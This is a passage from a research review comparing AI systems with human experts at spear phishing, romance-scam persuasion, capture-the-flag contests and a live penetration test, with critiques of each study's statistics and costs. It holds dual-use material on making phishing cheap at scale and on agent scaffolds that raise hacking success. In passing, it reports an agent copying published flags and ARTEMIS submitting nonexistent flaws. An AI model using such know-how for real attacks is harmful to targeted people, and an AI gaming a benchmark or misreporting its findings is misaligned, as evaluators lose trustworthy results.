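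Between the two studies, the best click rate for AI emails rose from 44% to 54% and the rate for expert emails fell from 79% to 54%, so the gap closed mostly because the expert emails did worse. Heiding and colleagues conclude that models improved greatly, but the studies used different emails and different participants, so they can't show how much the models improved. The peer-reviewed version by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, reports the same 101 people and the same click rates, so it is not a replication.

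### Two large university trials

*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger test on about 9,000 employees of a university. The emails imitated messages from a colleague's hacked account. Emails written by language models were as effective overall as those written by communications professionals, and significantly more effective in one scenario. The researchers also recorded whether people entered their login details, which is closer to real harm than a click. However, communications professionals do not normally deceive people, so they are a weaker baseline than professional attackers.

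Czybik and colleagues tested emails written for individual recipients, which neither that trial nor IBM's had done. Their study took place at a German university with 7,741 employees, of whom 4,010 had information about themselves online. They randomly chose 100 of these to receive spear-phishing emails written by a senior security researcher with expertise in phishing. Language models wrote to 3,310 others. The researcher had the same kind of public information as the models, and at most five minutes to research each person and two minutes to write.

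The researcher spent only seven minutes on each email, and these emails had a click rate of 24.2% (24 of 99 delivered), compared with about 10% for the models' emails (330 of 3,177). The researcher led by about 14 percentage points (interval 5 to 22), which is the models' clearest loss in any of the phishing studies.

But the models were weak, because Czybik and colleagues wanted to imitate an attacker who avoids online services and so used small models that could run on their own hardware. They fine-tuned a model with 14 billion parameters on examples by GPT-4o to write the emails. In a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles of people than these models did. The result also depends on a single human writer, who may have been unusually good. A cheap automated system did worse than one expert, but a stronger model might not have.

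The rest of the employees received one of two generic emails. The one from GPT-4o had a click rate of 3.7%, and the one that people had adapted from the university's earlier phishing training had a click rate of 4.1%. The interval for this difference runs from about −0.9 to 1.6 percentage points. The two rates were much closer than in the 101-person experiment, but the comparison again used only one email from each side.

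Czybik and colleagues say that personalization by language models almost tripled the click rate. But most of the generic emails went to employees with no public information, who clicked less often than the others. Among employees with public information, generic emails had an average click rate of about 6%, and the rate for personalized emails was a little under twice that. This is still a larger benefit than personal data gave in the political conversations, perhaps because people act on an email only if it seems relevant.

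All employees had received a warning that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered every click rate. The researchers also arranged for the spam filter to let the emails through. This may not have mattered much, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when they tested it.

### A training company's results from 2023 to 2025

The best-known claim that AI has overtaken people at phishing comes from Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025). Hoxhunt sells anti-phishing training to companies and sends their employees simulated attacks. It compared emails written by AI with emails written by its red team, professionals who attack an organization with its permission.

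| Date | AI click rate | Red team click rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| November 2024 | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| March 2025 | 2.78% | 2.25% |

In 2023, Hoxhunt sent four phishing emails written by ChatGPT and four written by people to 53,127 users, according to Security Magazine. Later tests used an AI agent that had access to details such as the recipient's job and country, and Hoxhunt improved the agent between tests.

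Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt's research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) highlights the click rates behind Hoxhunt's headline result. The AI's rate was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2023, and it overtook the red team because the red team's rate had almost halved. Hoxhunt warns against comparing the rates across years because its method changed. The last two tests are more alike, and between them the AI's rate rose by about a third while the red team's barely changed, which is some evidence that the agent improved.

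Hoxhunt leaves out most of the information needed to judge the 2025 result. It sent 70,000 AI emails in each of the last two tests, but does not give the number of red team emails, the number of people who wrote them, or any confidence intervals. If it also sent 70,000 red team emails, the confidence interval for the AI's lead of 0.53 points would run from about 0.4 to 0.7. If it sent only 2,000, the interval would include zero. Hoxhunt also does not say whether it assigned recipients at random. If it did not, the AI emails may have gone to people who were easier to fool.

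Hoxhunt's agent was assigned both to write new attacks and to improve attacks that people had written. Hoxhunt does not report results for the two tasks separately, so some of the AI's success may be due to the human authors. The company also has a commercial interest in the result, since the same page advertises the agent as part of its training product. Its figures suggest that AI outperformed the red team in 2025, but they are weaker evidence than the university trials.

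### A week of messages, and voice calls

Some frauds depend on a long relationship rather than one email. In romance-baiting scams, criminals befriend or court someone online for weeks and then persuade them to put money into a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could build this kind of trust. Each of the 22 participants texted two partners for seven days, believing both were people. One was a person and the other was a scaffold running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

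Participants gave the model higher trust scores overall (p = 0.007) and sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The model succeeded with 46% of participants and the human partners with 18%, which implies 10 people and 4 people. With so few people, a standard paired test would find this difference significant only if all four who installed the human's app had also installed the model's. The model also offered a productivity app while the person offered a puzzle app, so one app may have been more appealing.

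The human partners worked at a university and had six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues point out that these partners lacked a real scammer's months of practice. They also chatted as part of their normal job, and the model may have seemed more attentive partly because it had no other tasks. One participant called it "a very good listener". The experiment is reasonable evidence that a model can win trust better than briefly trained people, but it did not compare the model with experienced scammers.

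Evidence on voice phishing is thinner. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) introduced ViKing, a system that automates fraudulent calls. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners did worse than chance at telling AI-generated scam calls from human recordings. This result does not show whether people would do what the caller asked.

The newest model named in these comparisons is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Later models outperformed champion debaters in typed conversation, so the phishing results may understate what current models can do.

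### The cost of a successful deception

An attacker does not need better emails than a human expert's if the emails are much cheaper. Suppose each email costs *c* to make and send, a recipient clicks with probability *p*, and a click leads to a payment with probability *q*. The average cost of each successful deception is then

$$\text{cost per success}=\frac{c}{p\,q}$$

Halving the cost of a phishing email increases the attacker's clicks per dollar as much as doubling its click rate, but the lower cost is not evidence that the email is more persuasive.

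Heiding and colleagues estimated these quantities for their experiment. They allowed 30 minutes for an expert email and one minute for an automated one, at an American wage of $34.55 an hour, plus a few cents for sending and computing. They set *q* to 2.35%, a typical rate at which clicks on legitimate marketing lead to sales, and assumed that each success brings in $136. The first and last columns below follow from their figures, and the middle column changes one assumption.

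| | Expert writes to each person | Expert writes one email for 24 people | Automated system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per recipient | $17.29 | $0.73 | $0.63 |
| Cost per click | $32 | $1.35 | $1.16 |
| Cost per success | $1,360 | $57 | $49 |

In the first column, human spear phishing is far from profitable, but the middle column is closer to the experiment, in which the whole expert group received the same email. Dividing the 30 minutes among the 24 recipients removes nearly all of the automated system's cost advantage. Heiding and colleagues reply that one email can suit a small group with common interests but not a large and varied one. The cost advantage therefore depends on how many different emails the attacker needs.

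They also estimate that building the system would take 260 hours of work, worth about $16,000. They calculate that it would have to target about 10,000 people to break even, using a lower foreign wage for the attacker's time. Their claim that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable applies to large campaigns. Nobody knows the value of *q* for phishing, and the calculation leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money.

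The German trial shows how an attacker can gain from worse emails if they are cheaper. The researcher needed almost 12 hours to write 100 emails, or seven minutes each, while the models averaged 45 seconds per email on a single graphics processor. The automated emails cost about 3 cents each, or about 30 cents per click. At the same American wage, the researcher's emails cost about $4 each, or $17 per click, even though recipients were more than twice as likely to click on them. The automated campaign was larger and got 330 clicks, while the researcher's got 24. A single click can be enough to let an attacker into an organization, though a large campaign also gives defenders more chances to spot a pattern. Czybik and colleagues note that a filter could have caught their emails by the repeated sender names.

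Some scam operations still rely on people. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of romance-baiting operations, including trafficking victims forced to work in them. In one operation with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding victims and winning their trust, mostly by text. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT every day, for tasks such as translating and drafting replies. But none described a fully automated scam, and they said this was mainly because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model.

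## Capture-the-flag contests between AI and human teams

Capture-the-flag contests (CTFs) are hacking competitions. The organizers hide a secret string, the flag, behind a weakness in a program, an encrypted message or a website. A team proves it has found the weakness by submitting the flag. Usually, every team gets the same puzzles and the same time limit, which ranges from a day to more than a week. Harder puzzles earn more points, the highest total wins, and the faster team ranks higher in a tie.

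A capture-the-flag (CTF) contest provides a human baseline without researchers having to recruit or pay anyone. Hundreds or thousands of motivated people attempt the same puzzles under the same time limit. The puzzles are usually new, so a model can't have read the solutions during training. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) describes a study called CTFusion in which AI agents solved 14.4% of puzzles from past contests but only 6.3% in live ones. When the researchers gave one agent web search for the old puzzles, its logs showed 63 cases of copying a published flag. The lower live score may also reflect harder puzzles.

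Most contests let anyone enter, so the standard varies enormously, which weakens this baseline. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) class picoCTF (for school pupils) as the easiest level, university contests as moderate, and the contest at the DEF CON hacking conference as expert level.

### Palisade Research's two contests

In March 2025, the AI safety organization Palisade Research invited developers to enter AI agents in two contests against people. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests and training, hosted both. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, report the results:

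| Agent | AI vs. Humans (20 puzzles) | Cyber Apocalypse (62 puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 solved, 20th | 20 solved, 859th |
| Claude Code, run by Palisade | 19 solved, 21st | 5 solved, 2,496th |
| FCT | 19 solved, 30th | – |
| Imperturbable | 19 solved, 33rd | – |
| Cyagent | 18 solved, 34th | – |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 solved, 65th | – |
| React&Plan, run by Palisade | 14 solved, 66th | 2 solved, 3,199th |
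| Aider, run by Palisade | – | 3 solved, 2,953rd |

Palisade chose the puzzles in the first contest to suit the agents. The puzzles covered only cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form), and none required contacting another machine. Palisade also set the difficulty so that its React&Plan agent would solve about half. That agent did better than expected, and four of the seven agents missed only one puzzle.

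With scores this high, the final ranking depended heavily on speed. Nineteen human teams solved all 20 puzzles, according to Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), so CAI in 20th place was the fastest of the teams that missed one. The puzzle that defeated the agents was also the hardest for people. Extra work on the scaffold made no difference to the number solved either. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on theirs and Imperturbable's developer 17 hours, while Palisade gave Claude Code, Anthropic's standard coding agent, little more than instructions for solving CTF puzzles. (Hack The Box counts eight AI teams, five of which solved 19 puzzles, but it also puts the best of them 20th.)

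The agents kept pace with the fastest human teams, which included experienced professional players. One said he had played for "a couple of internationally-ranked teams with years of experience". These players said they were fast because they knew the standard techniques for such puzzles.

Hack The Box's annual Cyber Apocalypse contest, held a week later, was much larger and more varied. About two-thirds of its puzzles required interacting with an external machine, which Palisade's scaffolds could not handle well. Partly for this reason, Claude Code solved 5 of 62 puzzles, compared with 19 of 20 in the earlier contest. CAI, the only agent from outside Palisade, solved 20 of the 62.

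### Counting only the teams that scored

Petrov and Volkov's headline results are a top-5% finish in the first contest and a top-10% finish in the second. Both percentages are based on all registered teams, many of which solved no challenges.

In the first contest, 403 teams registered and 158 scored by solving at least one puzzle. CAI placed 20th, which is in the top 5.0% of registered teams (20/403) and the top 12.7% of those that scored (20/158). In Cyber Apocalypse, 8,129 teams registered and 3,994 scored, so 859th place is in the top 10.6% of registered teams and the top 21.5% of those that scored.

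Neither way of counting is clearly right. Including teams that registered but never opened a puzzle makes the AI look better than it was, since those teams provide no evidence about human ability. Counting only the teams that scored overstates human performance, because it also leaves out teams that tried for hours and failed. The fairest figure is probably between the two percentages, and even the less favourable one puts CAI ahead of more than three-quarters of the teams that scored.

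### The length of puzzle the agents could solve

Petrov and Volkov used Cyber Apocalypse to estimate a 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. For each puzzle, they measured how long people took from first opening it to submitting the flag. They then estimated how the agents' chance of success fell as the human time rose, and found the human time at which it reached 50%.

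That point was at about one hour of human effort, though the exact figure depends on whose times are used. It was 1.3 hours based on times from the top 1% of human teams, according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*.

Petrov and Volkov write that agents can "reliably" solve puzzles of up to an hour, but agents fail half the time on puzzles at the horizon. The human times are also rough. They include any time a team spent asleep or on another puzzle after opening the files, which makes puzzles seem longer than they were. They also leave out teams that never found the flag and would have needed the longest, which makes puzzles seem shorter. The estimate is best taken as an order of magnitude for the agents of early 2025.

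### Claude in student and expert contests

Anthropic entered Claude in seven security contests in 2025, including Palisade's first one:

| Contest | Opponents | Claude's result |
|---|---|---|
| Collegiate cyber defence, qualifier (February) | College teams | 10th of 28 |
| picoCTF (March) | Mainly school pupils | 297th of 10,460, with 32 of 41 puzzles solved |
| AI vs. Humans (March) | Open to anyone | 30th of 161, with 19 of 20 solved |
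| Collegiate cyber defence, regional (March) | College teams that had qualified | 6th of 9 |
| PlaidCTF (April) | Experts | None solved |
| DEF CON qualifier (April) | Experts | None solved |
| Airbnb's contest (June) | Invited teams from technology companies | 39th of about 180, with 15 of 30 solved |

In picoCTF, Claude placed in the top 2.8% of all teams and the top 4.5% of the 6,533 that scored any points. A month later, it solved no puzzles in PlaidCTF. About 70% of teams also solved none, so Claude did no worse than most entrants, but it was far below the teams competing to win.

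Claude would have placed much higher in Airbnb's contest if the contest had lasted only an hour. It solved 13 puzzles in the first 60 minutes, which put it in fourth place, in the top 2 or 3% of teams. It solved only two more in the next two days and finished in about the top 22%. Claude solved the easier puzzles quickly and then stalled on the rest, while human teams kept making progress.

Speed also affected Claude's place in Palisade's contest, where it was probably the entry listed as FCT. The researcher in charge was moving into a new apartment and started Claude 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculates that Claude would have finished 22nd instead of 30th if it had started on time. Several copies of Claude worked on different puzzles at the same time, which a small human team can't easily match.

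Some of Claude's failures had little to do with hacking skill. In one defence contest, a server displayed an animated aquarium whenever anyone logged on. The animation's text filled Claude's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. The software then passed a summary to a fresh copy of Claude, which lost track of the login attempt. In picoCTF, Claude made its slowest progress when a researcher passed information to it through a chat window, and it did much better with direct access to standard hacking tools.

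The defence contests are weaker comparisons than the others. In the qualifier, the organizers' attackers targeted Claude less aggressively than they targeted the human teams, and in the regional contest, Claude did not have to protect physical equipment such as security cameras.

AICrypto, a test that Shapira also describes, compared 17 models with human experts on cryptography. The best model scored 97.8% on multiple-choice questions, above the best human's 94.1%. But on practical CTF puzzles, the best model scored about 55%, while the experts averaged 81.2%. The text that models learn from contains many facts about cryptography, but turning those facts into a working attack takes a long series of correct steps, and one mistake can ruin the result.

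### A contest at a university

Tang and colleagues, from William & Mary and IBM Research, compared agents with human teams in a 24-hour contest on campus. A security firm helped them write 17 new puzzles, worth 7,700 points in total. They tested 12 agents, combining four scaffolds with three Claude models. The best agent, a proprietary scaffold running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 points in about four hours of running time for less than $100. That score would have placed it second among the human teams.

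This human baseline was modest. Of the 95 people in the contest, 41 took part in the study, of whom 34 were undergraduates and 17 had never played in a CTF. The researchers also gave them an AI assistant with access to the same models. The result therefore shows that an agent working alone did better than most student teams, including some that had AI help.

The second-place result was the best of 12, selected after the fact. But the next two agents would have come third and fifth, so it was not a fluke. All three used the assistant-style scaffolds, which let the model install tools and run commands freely. The model mattered even more, as the best agent's scaffold scored only 1,100 points with the older and smaller Claude Haiku 3.5. The agents also benefited from selection among attempts, because each had up to three at every puzzle, with a larger budget each time.

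The researchers then asked the proprietary agent's developers to give it hints on the five puzzles it had missed. The agent solved two of them, which raised its score to 5,700 points and put it ahead of every human team. One of the two involved a program with a graphical window, and the agent had used up its budget trying to run the program on a system with no display. A person told it to examine the program's code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested that it look at more of the code.

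A little expert help was therefore enough to move the agent from second place to first. But Tang and colleagues found that students using the assistant often limited its performance by giving it poor instructions. Some less skilled students repeatedly asked for new answers in the hope that one would work, which succeeded only 13% of the time.

### NeuroGrid, November 2025

Hack The Box ran a much larger comparison, called NeuroGrid, from 20 to 23 November 2025. AI-agent teams and human-only teams had 72 hours to solve the same 36 puzzles. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a report for security managers, analyses the 958 human teams and 120 AI teams that attempted at least one puzzle.

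In Hack The Box's comparison, AI teams solved puzzles at 3.2 times the rate of human teams overall. The ratio fell to 2.84 among the top 25% of teams, 2.3 among the top 10% and 1.69 among the top 5%.

Hack The Box calculated the 3.2 by dividing the AI solve rate by the human solve rate for each puzzle, then averaging the ratios. This gives a lot of weight to puzzles that few people solved. Suppose AI and human teams both solve one puzzle 50% of the time, but the AI teams solve another 5% of the time and the human teams 1%. The ratios are 1 and 5, which average 3. But the AI teams have solved 27.5% of the puzzles overall and the human teams 25.5%, a ratio of only 1.08.

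Other figures from Hack The Box allow a rough check. Among teams that solved at least one puzzle, AI teams solved 27% of the puzzles and human teams 16%, a ratio of about 1.7. Only 441 of the 958 human teams solved anything, compared with 87 of the 120 AI teams. Including the teams that solved nothing lowers the rates to about 20% and 7% and raises the ratio to about 2.7. More than half of the AI teams' lead in that ratio therefore comes from human teams that never solved a puzzle. Human teams solved even the puzzles labelled "very easy" only 19.1% of the time.

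The best human team solved all 36 puzzles, while the best AI team solved 32. This is compatible with an AI advantage of 1.69 times in the top 5%. If Hack The Box took the top 5% of each group, it compared about 48 human teams with six AI teams, and the best of the 48 could be far above their average. Every AI team failed the same three puzzles, so even their combined solutions would have fallen short of the winner's.

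The 36–32 result dates from November 2025. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives this date and distinguishes the result from Hack The Box's 2026 contest. Some summaries misdate the result to 2026, when the company published its report.

The evidence on speed is less consistent. According to Hack The Box, AI teams in the top 5% solved puzzles about four times as fast as human teams, and AI teams overall were 1.4 times as fast. But Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes the AI teams overall as marginally slower. Hack The Box sells training in using AI for security, so it has a commercial interest in showing both that AI helps and that human skill still matters.

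### How far people steered the AI teams

The agents in Palisade's first contest worked autonomously, but accounts conflict on whether those in NeuroGrid did. Hack The Box describes NeuroGrid's AI teams as "human-in-the-loop" and "AI-augmented". In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca, whose AI team came fifth, calls NeuroGrid an "AI-only" contest in which agents competed autonomously. He describes his own role as "purely supervisory" and says he solved no puzzles himself.

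According to his more detailed description, he started the agents, chose which models to use, and moved unsolved puzzles from one system to another. When an agent gave up, he encouraged it to try a new approach. In a phase he labels "Human-in-the-Loop", he solved five of his roughly 30 puzzles by working more interactively with a model.

An AI team in NeuroGrid is therefore best understood as one or more people operating agents, with the agents doing most or all of the technical work. It is unknown how much the other teams helped their agents, and the amount probably varied. The best AI team solved 32 puzzles, but this does not show what an agent can do alone. It may also understate what the models of the time could do, because budgets and human choices limited the AI teams. For example, 0ca was trying to save money and waited until the last day to try GPT-5.1-Codex, which then solved four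 more puzzles, two of them hard.

### The contests of 2026

An AI system came first in at least one open contest in 2026. The security company Veria Labs entered BSidesSF CTF with software that runs several models on each puzzle at once and shares useful discoveries between them. Shapira reports that it solved all 52 puzzles and ranked first of 688 teams. But 16 teams had the maximum score, so a tie-break decided their order. The puzzles were too easy to show whether the system was better than the other top-scoring teams.

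Codegate, held in Seoul on 23 and 24 July, was a harder test. The university KAIST and the contest's organizers built an "AI Hacker" and entered it in the final as a special guest (The Korea Times, *Mind against machine*, 2026). It faced 20 teams from eight countries that had qualified through a preliminary round (박, *88개국 3333명 참가 '코드게이트 2026' 성료…韓 2·3위 차지*, 2026).

The AI was in seventh place at one point on the first day (김, 2026, *"KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경"*), but it finished 18th, ahead of only two or three teams (유, 2026, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*). Its fall resembles Claude's in Airbnb's contest, but seventh place may have meant little because ranks changed often that day. The result compares only one university's agent with the finalists, and a different agent or a stronger model might have done better. The finalists may also have used AI, since 유 attributes the winner's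 success to combining several AI models.

DEF CON's 2026 contest did not directly compare AI teams with human teams. The qualifier in May had 686 teams and penalized those that relied on AI alone to solve puzzles, according to 이, in *韓 화이트해커, 데프콘 CTF 34에서 2위·3위 달성…2022년 이후 최고 성적 기록*. Claude had solved nothing in the qualifier 13 months earlier, so the penalty suggests that the organizers now considered AI a serious competitor. Twelve teams went on to the final in August, where they attacked one another's systems while defending their own. The organizers allowed unrestricted use of AI in the final, and 이 does not mention a separate AI entrant. The security company AUTOCRYPT (2026) says that its staff came first of 83 teams in a smaller car-hacking contest at the same conference by directing several AI agents.

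### How the ranking depends on the field

An AI's rank in these contests depends on its opponents as much as on its own ability. Agents usually did better than most entrants in open contests, which attract many beginners and people who hardly play. Against teams that had already qualified or had years of experience, the agents often ranked near the bottom.

How far AI teams were behind the best teams also depended on how hard the puzzles were. In March 2025, the top agents solved all but one puzzle in a contest designed to suit them, but in April Claude solved none in two expert contests. In November, the best AI team in NeuroGrid, which had people operating its agents, solved four fewer puzzles than the best human team. In 2026, an AI system tied for the highest score at BSidesSF, while another finished 18th in the Codegate final.

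The agents had clearly improved by 2026, but different systems entered different contests, so these results don't form a single trend. The results count against the idea that models can't exceed the average author, since agents repeatedly did better than most of the people who entered. None shows an AI working alone beating the best human team on puzzles hard enough to reveal a difference in ability.

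## AI agents and ten professionals on a live university network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, compared AI agents with ten professionals in a penetration test, an authorized attempt to break into a real network and report its weaknesses. Their best agent placed second. Unlike a capture-the-flag puzzle, which always has a solution and a flag to confirm it, a penetration test requires finding an unknown number of flaws and judging whether each apparent flaw is real.

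### The rules

The target was Stanford University's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines. Every participant, human or AI, had a student-level account and worked from the same kind of virtual machine.

The researchers recruited the professionals through referrals, professional organizations and online communities. Five of the ten said they had found critical flaws in published software, and one ran a penetration testing firm. Each had four days of access, could work for up to ten hours, and received $2,000 regardless of what they found. The researchers told them to work as they would for a client and to put serious flaws first.

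Lin and colleagues built their own scaffold, ARTEMIS. A supervising model keeps a list of tasks and assigns them to sub-agents. In this test, up to eight sub-agents worked at once. A separate module tries to reproduce each reported flaw before ARTEMIS submits it. If the supervisor stops early, ARTEMIS summarizes the progress so far and starts a new session, so it can keep working for many hours.

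Two versions of ARTEMIS took part. One used GPT-5 throughout. The other, called the mixed version here, used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents and switched the supervisor among five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten hours. They also tested several existing scaffolds.

### How the scoring worked

A contestant's total score adds up two numbers for each of its *n* valid findings:

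$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(TC_i+W_i)$$

*W* is the severity weight, which is 8 for a critical flaw, 5 for high severity, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for a finding that is merely informative. *TC* is technical complexity. It depends on how hard the flaw is to detect (*DC*) and to exploit (*EC*), each on a scale from 1 to 10:

$$TC=\begin{cases}DC+EC & \text{if the contestant exploited the flaw}\\ DC-0.2\,EC & \text{if the contestant only confirmed it}\end{cases}$$

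A critical flaw rated 3 on both scales earns 3 + 3 + 8 = 14 points if the contestant exploits it, and 3 − 0.6 + 8 = 10.4 points if the contestant only confirms it. Oddly, when a contestant confirms two equally serious flaws but exploits neither, the second line of the formula gives fewer points for the one that is harder to exploit.

Lin and colleagues deliberately rewarded complexity more than normal penetration testing does. Clients usually want to hear about easily exploited flaws first, so the professionals may have lost points by following their instructions.

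### Ranking the contestants in other ways

Fifteen contestants submitted findings. The table shows the top four and the other AI agents:

| Place | Contestant | Valid findings | Severity | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participant 1 | 13 of 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed | 9 of 11 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Participant 2 | 8 of 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Participant 4 | 13 of 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
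| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS ranks second on total score and severity, third on complexity and number of valid findings, but tenth on the share of its submissions that were valid (82%).

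It would come second or third under any weighting of severity and complexity. It could not come first, because a weighting that favoured severity enough to lift it above Participant 1 would also lift Participant 4 above both.

However, ARTEMIS's lead over third place may be smaller than the table shows. The paper's appendix lists six critical findings for Participant 4, which would give a severity score of 72 under the formula, rather than 64. Participant 4 would then be third with 93.8 points, 1.4 behind ARTEMIS, which is less than the weight of 2 given to a single low-severity flaw.

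The ten professionals together found 49 different flaws, most of which were each found by only one or two people. Several professionals working for the same client would therefore have produced a much longer list than ARTEMIS, whose second place only ranks it against individual professionals.

### The same model in different scaffolds

GPT-5 beat five of the ten professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS. It beat two in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and none in CyAgent, a scaffold from earlier research on hacking puzzles. It scored zero in the MAPTA scaffold, where it refused the task, and in the Incalmo scaffold, which stalled at an early stage. Claude Sonnet 4 also refused the task in Claude Code but not in ARTEMIS, so these zero scores don't measure hacking skill.

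The agents also worked for very different lengths of time. Jones (2025) reports in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* that Codex stopped after 17 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours, while ARTEMIS was still submitting findings after eight and a half hours. Jones works for Gray Swan AI, a company that took part in the study and sells AI security products. Restarting Codex until it had also run for ten hours would have shown how much of ARTEMIS's lead came from running longer.

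Persistence matters less on short tasks. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the live network, switching from CyAgent to ARTEMIS almost tripled its score. A model's results on puzzles in a simple scaffold may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on a long engagement.

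In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran a more controlled test on 104 web hacking challenges. They tested GPT-5 in three general coding agents with the same spending limit per challenge. On the first pass, it solved 70 challenges in Codex, 57 in OpenCode and 58 in Pi. Newer models then did substantially better in an unchanged Codex, so a scaffold that made a large difference in 2025 might matter less now.

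Pi solved only 46 of the same challenges on its second pass. Lin and colleagues ran each version of ARTEMIS once, and a second run might have given quite a different score. Having only one run of each also weakens their explanation that the gap between the two versions came from the models' knowledge of cybersecurity.

### What each side missed

Eight of the ten professionals found a web page that gave anyone control of a Windows machine. ARTEMIS worked through text commands and had trouble with graphical interfaces. It reported minor configuration errors on the same system and moved on, missing the critical flaw. The best professionals were more likely to keep working on a weakness to see how much further they could get.

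ARTEMIS also reported more nonexistent flaws than the professionals did. In one case, it claimed to have logged in with a default password when the server had only sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at a screen would have noticed at once. Of the GPT-5 version's 11 submissions, four were false and one was a duplicate, compared with one false report and one duplicate among the professionals' 71.

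Using text commands gave ARTEMIS an advantage on an older server. Six professionals found a weakness in a modern server's management page, but none found the same weakness in the older one, because their browsers refused to load its outdated page and they gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS got into the older server. ARTEMIS could also follow several leads at once, whereas Participant 2 noticed a vulnerable directory server, planned to investigate it later and never went back.

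### Giving the agent hints

Lin and colleagues then tested whether ARTEMIS could find four flaws that people had found but it had missed. They gave the GPT-5 version five levels of hint for each flaw and up to two hours per attempt. It found each flaw at least once, and they concluded that its main difficulty was recognizing flaws rather than exploiting them.

The detailed results give this conclusion only moderate support. ARTEMIS found the flaw in eight of the 20 attempts. It found three of the four flaws with the most detailed hints, but only the critical flaw on the Windows machine when it knew just which machine to examine. It also found that flaw with a medium hint, but not with the most detailed one. (The paper's text wrongly gives the two successful levels as medium and high.) ARTEMIS had only one attempt at each level, so luck could easily produce this pattern.

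Being told which machine to examine is also a large hint on a network of 8,000 machines. Many of the failed attempts ended with ARTEMIS reporting a less serious flaw on the right machine, as it had in the main test. This suggests that it stopped searching too soon after finding its first flaw.

Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, saw something similar in an older agent running on the model Kimi K2.5. In the stalled runs they reviewed, the agent had the evidence it needed but never turned it into a specific plan of attack. Adding a memory system did not help.

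### What an hour of testing costs

In their summary, Lin and colleagues compare $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 an hour for professionals. The $18 version placed seventh. The mixed version, which placed second, cost $59 an hour, almost as much as a professional.

The $60 figure comes from the average US salary for a penetration tester, $125,034 a year. Multiplying each hourly rate by ten hours gives a rough cost for each valid finding:

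| | Cost of ten hours | Valid findings | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | $182 | 6 | $30 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed | $590 | 9 | $66 |
| Average professional, at salary | $600 | 6.9 | $87 |
| Average professional, at the study's fee | $2,000 | 6.9 | $290 |

The GPT-5 version cost the least per finding, but its total score of 53.2 was below the professionals' average of 61.2. At the salary rate, Participant 1's 13 findings would cost $46 each, which is less than the mixed version's cost per finding.

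Clients pay much more for a tester's work than the tester earns in salary. Slashdot's *AI Hackers Are Coming Dangerously Close to Beating Humans*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal article, gives the usual charge as $2,000 to $2,500 a day. Even the mixed version costs about a fifth to a quarter as much per hour.

The AI cost figures cover only payments for using the models, not the work of building ARTEMIS or the time of the people who supervised it. A researcher watched every agent throughout and could stop it, while a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network. Someone also has to check the agent's reports. In *AI pentesting in 2026* (2026), a survey by the security company Pentest-Tools.com, 87.8% of the 147 practitioners who had used AI to generate findings said that at least 5% of those findings needed significant manual checking. The company sells testing tools and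 may have an interest in this result, but ARTEMIS also made false reports.

### How far the result can be trusted

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that ten people are too few for a meaningful significance test. If both versions of ARTEMIS were exactly as good as professionals picked at random from the same pool, at least one of them would still finish in the top two of the 12 about 32% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with ARTEMIS being no better than a typical professional. Even that would be well above an average-author ceiling, since most people who write about computers online could not do this job.

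Participant 1, the only person to beat the mixed version of ARTEMIS, had scouted the network's public side extensively before the test began. Without Participant 1, ARTEMIS would have come first. But the professionals had no financial reason to keep looking once they had found something, so a bonus for each serious flaw might have raised their scores.

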